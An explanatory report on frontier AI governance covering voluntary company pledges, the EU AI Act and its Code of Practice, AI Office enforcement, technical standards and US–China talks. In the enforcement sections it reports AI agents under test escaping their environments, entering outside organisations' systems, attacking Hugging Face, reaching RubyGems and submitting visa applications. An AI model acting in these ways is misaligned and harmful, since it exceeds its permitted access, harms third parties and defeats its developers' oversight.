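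The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants to include developing countries, connect rule-making with science, and make AI governance work in practice. Shared thresholds would fit this agenda, but someone would have to propose them. The Swiss government has set aside nearly 6 million francs and chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to lead the work, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In the column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, warns that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

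### How good are the companies' frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scoring of the twelve frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

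In the version released in December 2025, the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from each other, but they would still fall well short of what is expected in older industries. Most had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified what capabilities would make them pause development, although they had promised something close to this in Seoul.

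Stelling and colleagues point out that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company that made promises it never intended to keep could outscore a careful one with a short framework. Studying conduct instead would be hard, because Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

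*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on pledges they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but not disclosed it, because describing defences in public can help thieves. Public documents are therefore a poor way to check that pledge, and an inspector with confidential access would do better.

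The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on keeping such commitments. That advice may have helped them, but companies that signed in the first round also scored better than those that signed later, and the study suggests that the early signers' business practices already matched the pledges more closely. High scores are therefore weak evidence that signing a pledge changes what a company does.

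### When companies choose their own thresholds

Companies can answer the same question about biological weapons in ways that nobody can compare. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "high" threshold at giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with 2021 tools. A model that reaches this threshold needs strong safeguards before release. In August 2025 xAI instead required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous questions in a test.

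OpenAI's threshold is based on how much a model could help, and xAI's on how often it refuses. Under xAI's rule, a model that gave excellent answers to 49 out of 1,000 dangerous questions would pass, while a weaker model that gave useless answers to 60 would fail. OpenAI's rule comes closer to measuring the danger, but xAI's is easier to check because OpenAI has to judge what counts as "meaningful" help.

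The choice of baseline matters just as much. To take invented numbers, suppose novices can complete 10 per cent of a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises that by 5 percentage points. Two companies promise not to release a model that raises it by 15 points or more. The first compares its models with the tools of 2021 and reaches its limit at the third model, when novices can complete 25 per cent. The second compares each new model with the best one already on sale, so it never measures a rise of more than 5 points. By the tenth model, novices can complete 60 per cent of the procedure, and the second company has still kept its promise. To prevent this, a shared threshold would need a shared baseline.

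A company can also change its thresholds when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would determine the pace of AI development.

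Both decisions fit the two-state example, with companies in place of states. A company that stays strict while its rivals are lax gets the worst payoff, so it makes its strictness depend on theirs. That can work if each company can see what the others are doing. But the Seoul commitments created no monitor to report this, and a company under commercial pressure may be quick to believe that a rival has cheated.

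### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7's code comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. It lists eleven actions that organisations developing advanced AI should take, including identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting incidents, protecting their models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

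In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Organisations fill in a seven-part questionnaire, with topics ranging from risk evaluation and security to research and work for the public good, and the OECD publishes their answers online. The OECD does not verify the answers, and organisations that do not take part face no penalty.

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, as had several Japanese technology and telecommunications companies, but Meta and xAI had not. Larger companies generally described more elaborate ways of testing their systems. Tools for tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were rare outside a few big technology firms. These findings can help a company learn what others do, but they cannot establish whether anyone's models are safe, because they rely on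 what the companies chose to write.

One question is how an organisation defines and classifies risks, including unreasonable ones. OpenAI could answer with its capability thresholds and xAI with its limit on dangerous answers, and both answers would be complete. Differences between companies therefore remain, though standard questions make them easier to find.

Political support for the process has also been uneven. An updated questionnaire appeared alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in May 2026. A month later, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian, France, but left the Hiroshima process out of their final texts, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

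The OECD could make the reports more credible without a new treaty. It already runs demanding peer reviews of governments' action against bribery, which include country visits. It could similarly pick a few AI reports each year and ask the companies for evidence behind some of their answers. Choosing five of 20 reports at random would give each company a one-in-four chance of having to produce its test records. Some companies might stop reporting rather than accept this, but their withdrawal would be public, and governments could ask them why.

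### Trump's agreement with six companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of American AI companies signed what the White House called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The agreement's structure comes from corporate finance. Each company promises "robust internal controls", internal monitoring of those controls, an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to review the audit findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News'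 *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that it is not legally enforceable.

The government did appoint people to follow it up. A task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whom Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, cites. In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

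| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

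These dates make the agreement easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and each company writes its own standards, which may be weak. The agreement also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Financial audits have much stronger legal backing. After the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed in the United States to assess their financial controls and have independent board committees oversee their auditors. The auditors check accounts against common accounting rules, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The 2026 agreement copies the use of auditors and committees but not the common rules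 or the penalties. Those could still follow, since the agreement states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may also give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. But Tanner and colleagues note that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not specify what the government should evaluate during that time. So neither the auditors nor the government has a common standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous.

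### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

Speed is an advantage of the Seoul commitments. Companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined without a vote in any parliament, and most of the frameworks appeared within nine months. Agreeing on a treaty's definitions alone would probably have taken longer.

Companies also knew more about their models than governments did. In 2024 nobody had a well-tested way to measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon, so it was reasonable to let companies try different thresholds. A company could reach 52 per cent by combining the best practices, which suggests that the experiment produced useful ideas. Somebody still had to collect them and decide which should become the minimum, as governments had more or less promised to do.

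Companies sometimes keep to limits they set themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House agreement. No law required this, and it must have been expensive. The decision is good evidence that a company's internal standards can affect what it does, but weaker evidence about the industry, because outsiders hear about the models held back and seldom learn which ones narrowly met the companies' standards.

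The experts Rugaber and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the White House agreement. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that companies deserved so much trust, given recent incidents in which AI models had hacked other organisations. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risk. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Narayanan's case is much stronger if laws follow the pledges within a year or two than if the pledges replace them.

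Pledges can lead to laws. The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. European law also makes similar promises binding. Once a framework has legal force, a regulator can demand evidence that the company follows it, which addresses the lack of both verification and sanctions.

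A law that holds each company to its own framework can punish the company with the most ambitious one. Suppose one company promises to stop training at a precise level of capability, and another promises to take "appropriate measures". If both continue past that level, only the first has clearly broken its promise, and its lawyers will advise it to write a vaguer framework next time. To prevent this, a legislature has to set a minimum threshold that applies to every developer, whatever its framework promises. If countries chose different minimums, developers could still move risky work to the most permissive country, so the shared thresholds that governments promised in Seoul, but did not have in place in 2025, would still be useful to lawmakers.

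## Europe: binding AI rules and the technical standards behind them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, much as companies promised to do in Seoul. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that don't comply. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation with 46 member states, best known for its human rights court. Its AI treaty states principles and lets each government decide how to apply them.

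Neither text contains much technical detail. Standards committees, made up largely of volunteers from companies, are supposed to supply it. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard so far, covers how an organisation manages its AI.

| | EU AI Act (frontier models) | Council of Europe convention | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | EU lawmakers set the duties, and each developer sets its own risk limits | Governments agreed the principles, and each state chooses its measures | A committee of national standards bodies |
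| **How exact is it?** | Detailed procedures, with no common limit on risk | Broad principles | Detailed on management, silent on how safe a model must be |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | The European AI Office, which can demand access to model weights | Each state's own oversight body, and other governments through reports | An auditor that the company hires |
| **What follows a failure?** | Fines, or removal from the EU market | Discussion among the parties | Loss of the certificate |

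### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU has more power over its members than any other body considered so far. Its 27 governments can adopt a law like the AI Act by a qualified majority, and it then applies directly in every member state, including those that voted against it.

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> figure common elsewhere. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold.

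Compute is only a first filter, because a developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or influential. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Like the ozone treaty's adjustments, this process lets the threshold change without every country consenting again.

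Developers of models with systemic risk must do four more things:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

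In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did not change the threshold or these four duties, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, but it postponed other parts of the law. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
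|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the EU market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

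### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice to explain it. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the developer must estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, add safeguards if it is not, and explain all this to the AI Office.

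Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and OpenAI has since explained how its safety work follows it (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the law. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission by other means that its compliance is adequate.

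Signing a code does not fully protect a company. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general legal validity, and according to its preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies. Only a formal European standard can create that presumption, and none yet exists for frontier models.

### One developer's path through the system

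Suppose the ambitious developer in Ruritania, the imaginary country from the aviation example, wants to sell a new model in the EU. It plans a model with 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and will train it on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the product of these two numbers, or 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the model will cross the threshold.

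1. **Notify.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the condition, which can be before training starts. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before release.
2. **Write a framework.** The developer signs the Code, which gives it four weeks from the notice to finish a safety and security framework. This document sets out how it will test the model and which levels of risk it will accept. The AI Office receives a full copy within five working days.
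3. **Test.** The developer evaluates the model for the four named risks and any others it has identified. The Code generally expects outside evaluators to take part as well.
4. **Decide.** The developer compares the results with its own limits. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and test again, or not release the model.
5. **Report.** By the release date it sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.
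6. **Keep watching.** After release it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days, for major disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms.

Under the Act, no official approves the framework or licenses the model. The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer from the AI Office. The Office need not do anything if it is satisfied, so in practice a framework is accepted if the Office has not challenged it.

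Suppose the Office thinks the developer has underestimated the model's hacking ability. It can talk to the developer informally or request documents, and the developer risks a fine if its answers are incomplete or misleading. If the documents do not resolve the question, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such tests and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. With such logs, a company could learn the test questions and train its model to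 pass. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict sales or order the model off the EU market. In an emergency it can block a model before opening formal proceedings, provided it has initial evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

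The Commission can investigate a company and then fine it, which gives it stronger powers than any other AI body described so far. The UK institute can test models only if companies let it. The IAEA can inspect but depends on the Security Council to impose penalties.

The Omnibus also allowed the AI Office to enter business premises, examine records and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. The Office can use this power to enforce the rules on AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not the separate duties that apply to the underlying model. The power also covers only premises inside the EU. Most frontier developers train their models in data centres elsewhere, which European officials could not inspect unannounced.

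### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The developer mostly decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a limit itself, but it requires the developer to define measurable levels of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, to justify which levels it treats as unacceptable, and to leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something.

Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network in three attempts out of ten. The first company's framework requires further safeguards at one success in ten, so it has to hold its model back while it adds them. The second company's limit is five in ten, so it can go ahead. Both have followed their frameworks, and both may have followed the Code.

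Companies also chose their own limits under the Seoul commitments, but now a European official reads the complete framework, including parts the public never sees, and can ask the second company to defend its limit of five in ten. The company also has to send updates to the Office and explain them, so it cannot quietly abandon its limit.

The Office could turn this power into a common standard by ruling on individual cases. If it forced the second company to lower its limit to one in ten, other developers would probably adopt the same figure to avoid trouble. Case-by-case decisions would suit a field where nobody yet knows the right limit. They would also give considerable power to officials whose reasoning might stay confidential to protect trade secrets. If the Office published a summary of each decision, including the limit it considered too high, other companies and governments could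 learn from it.

### What the AI Office has enforced

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests were about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

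The safety requests covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The requests followed a summer of incidents during tests, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*).

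Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies. But a request for information is an early step, and the Commission would have to open formal proceedings before it could fine anyone. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Up to mid-October, the reported action against frontier developers was limited to questions and warnings.

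Three months is too short to judge a regulator, but the Office may struggle to do much more with its current staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each provider that received a request. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but guarantees no particular sum, because funding is subject to the EU's normal budget process. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise.

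Incident reporting has been weak so far. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI also filed no formal report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

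The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that broke into a company's server without doing damage might meet none of these conditions. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even without damage, would close most of this gap.

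### Do the rules reach a model that is still being tested?

The incidents exposed a dispute about when the Act starts to apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on sale. He said experts disagree on how the Office's powers apply before then.

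The Commission holds that duties on an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The law's text gives this some support. Developers must deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release, and they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. Neither rule would make much sense if the law did not apply to a model until its launch.

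The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside the laboratory. This exception fits poorly when an agent escapes from a simulated environment and attacks a real company, because the agent was never meant to act in the real world.

The duties probably cover testing of a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. It is less clear whether they cover a model that the developer keeps for its own use outside the EU. Such a model could be more dangerous, since companies use their strongest models internally first. The EU could remove the doubt by amending the exemption. Until then, a company facing a large fine would have a reasonable argument to make in court.

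Even a clear power to recall a model might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is now using another. He suggests that regulators spell out what safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. That would have been relevant to the summer's attacks, which all needed a connection to the outside world.

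### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed over the next nine months. The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

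The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it to principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and reliability. Governments must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban. Each government decides what those measures are, so it could ratify the Convention without requiring developers to run any particular test.

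The Convention is weakest on private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, each state must declare whether it will apply the same obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This compromise helped keep the United States in the negotiations, but it also means two parties to the treaty could treat the same developer very differently.

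States do not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

Each party must set up or choose its own oversight body, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. This system resembles the one under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but gives reviewers even less detail to ask about.

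The EU intends to carry out the Convention through the AI Act, so the Convention would change little for developers selling in the EU. It could matter more in countries with no AI law, where residents and campaign groups could hold their government to a legal commitment. The Conference would also give governments a place to negotiate a more precise agreement, as the ozone convention did before the Montreal Protocol. For now, the Convention offers very little protection against a dangerous frontier model.

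### How a technical standard gets written

Laws often state a general duty and leave engineers to define how to meet it. Internationally, a committee called SC 42 does most of this work for AI. Two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, set it up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, some private associations and some government agencies, and each country has one vote. China and the United States both take part, although China is outside the network of AI safety institutes.

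A national body or another committee first proposes a standard, and members vote on whether to start work on it. The national bodies then nominate experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, to write a working draft. The committee comments on each version until it is close to consensus. The draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process usually takes about three years.

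In Europe, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint AI committee called JTC 21, which can adopt an international standard or write its own. The European Commission requests standards to support a law, checks the finished text, and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it approves. The text is then a **harmonised standard**, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way.

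### Why the European standards were late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because the request came before lawmakers had agreed the final text of the Act, so the experts were writing standards for a law that was still changing. The experts also had to get dozens of national delegations to agree on subjects, such as protecting fundamental rights, that product engineers had rarely tried to standardise.

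JTC 21 could not simply copy the international standards either. The Commission's researchers found that those standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own aims, whereas the Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and rights. For example, a bank might reasonably decide that a lending model that treats applicants unfairly poses little risk to the bank itself.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to have small groups finish the most delayed drafts, and to let a draft that passed its public vote skip the usual final vote. This saved months but removed members' last chance to object.

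The Omnibus cites the delay in the standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment will apply 16 months later than planned. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, according to 高, though the deadline had been August 2025.

The frontier-model rules avoided this problem because a code of practice could take the place of a standard. The experts wrote the Code in about ten months, although the Commission published it two months after its legal deadline. This speed is a strong argument for starting with a code. A formal standard would give companies more legal certainty, but one that took three years to write would probably describe tests for models no longer in use.

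### What a management standard guarantees

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for it, assess risks and effects on people, choose safeguards, check whether they work and keep improving. An accredited auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

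A certificate is good evidence that someone in the company is responsible for AI risk and that written procedures exist. It helps customers choose between suppliers, and a company without these basics is unlikely to handle a dangerous model well. But the standard does not set a maximum level of risk or a minimum test score. The company decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor checks that it followed a proper process in deciding. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave out recommended safeguards if it gives reasons.

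Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. Its models still broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because they had certified a management system and not the behaviour of any model. A government therefore cannot treat the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

Frontier AI needs different standards that specify how to measure a dangerous capability and how reliable the measurement must be. The institutes' shared guidance on evaluations could be a starting point, but someone would still have to add the limit.

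### Who has too much influence?

Critics object that companies write the standards they will have to follow. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, while few came from civil society. Trade unions, consumer groups and environmental groups have a right to take part in European standardisation but cannot vote on the result. Taking part also requires years of meetings, which is much easier for a large company than for a charity.

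Companies have knowledge that the committees need. A standard for securing model weights, for example, would be worse if nobody who had defended them helped write it. The number of industry members on a committee also does not prove that they got what they wanted, since companies disagree with each other and smaller ones often want rules that their larger rivals oppose.

The objection is much stronger when a committee settles a question of values. Industry experts are well placed to say how to measure a model's error rate, but not how many wrongly rejected job applicants society should tolerate. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so leaving such choices to a private committee is harder to defend. Lawmakers could set the limits themselves and ask the committees only how to measure them. They have so far avoided this in both the frontier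 and high-risk rules, perhaps because they would be blamed if a limit proved wrong.

### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can shape business elsewhere. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules, since their companies already comply.

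The benefits of some of the AI Act's duties should easily extend beyond the EU. A developer that tests a model for biological risks before selling it in France has tested the same model it sells in Brazil. If it fixes a weakness during training, every customer benefits. Better protection of the model's weights also helps everyone, because a thief could use a stolen model anywhere.

Duties that apply at the point of sale are less likely to spread beyond Europe. A company can offer a restricted version in Europe and the full one elsewhere, or launch in Europe later. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, blaming uncertainty about European regulation. A recall, like the kill switch that Barbados wants, would not stop agents running abroad. It would protect Europe from those agents only if the lost revenue persuaded the developer to change the model itself.

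Evidence is mixed on whether other governments are copying the Act. South Korea passed a broad AI law with some similar features, and California's requirement that companies publish and follow a safety framework resembles part of the Code. But companies had already promised such frameworks in Seoul, so California may have been following those promises rather than the EU. Canada's AI bill, which also focused on high-impact uses, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

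The EU has also made its example less attractive by postponing the high-risk rules. A government considering a similar law could reasonably wait to see whether the EU's works. The frontier rules set a more attractive example, since they took effect on time and several leading American developers accepted the Code.

Their influence will depend heavily on what happens when the AI Office first asks for deep access to an unreleased American model. The White House has already tried to delay British testing of such models, and it might object more strongly to a regulator that can demand the weights. A developer could then face conflicting European and American laws, as it could under a British access law. But the EU market is much larger than Britain's, so the developer would have more reason to press Washington for a compromise. If it left the EU instead, it would avoid the fines for future models,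 and the Office would lose its main source of information about them.

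## The US–China incident channel and China's AI cooperation organisation

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so any international arrangement for AI safety depends heavily on whether those two governments cooperate. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Two months earlier, China and 28 other countries had signed an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose aims are much broader than those of the US–China arrangement.

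| | US–China channel and dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | The two governments, which have published none | Member governments, if they agree on common technical standards |
| **How exact is it?** | No public definition of an incident | Broad aims, such as safe and ethical AI |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | Nobody; each side reports on itself | Nobody, judging by its main functions |
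| **What follows a failure?** | No announced consequence | No penalty among its main functions |

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but reached no agreement, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI. A Chinese spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology and govern it better (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

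Expectations were low by the time Xi came to Washington in September. Trump said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments then issued nearly identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announcing a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

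The statements differ in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese government promised it "in" November. The White House also wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. If so, the Chinese government ignored the agreement within a day. Using different names for AI does little harm, but the two sides will need shared terms to define an incident.

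Neither statement limits what a developer may train or release, so the agreement is a form of monitoring rather than standard-setting. It is the mildest form, because each government would decide what to tell the other.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

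Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and also had trade and Iran to discuss (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by the end of the month. The leaders' conversation might count as the promised exchange of views, but an hour on topics ranging from farm exports to Taiwan left no time to compare testing methods.

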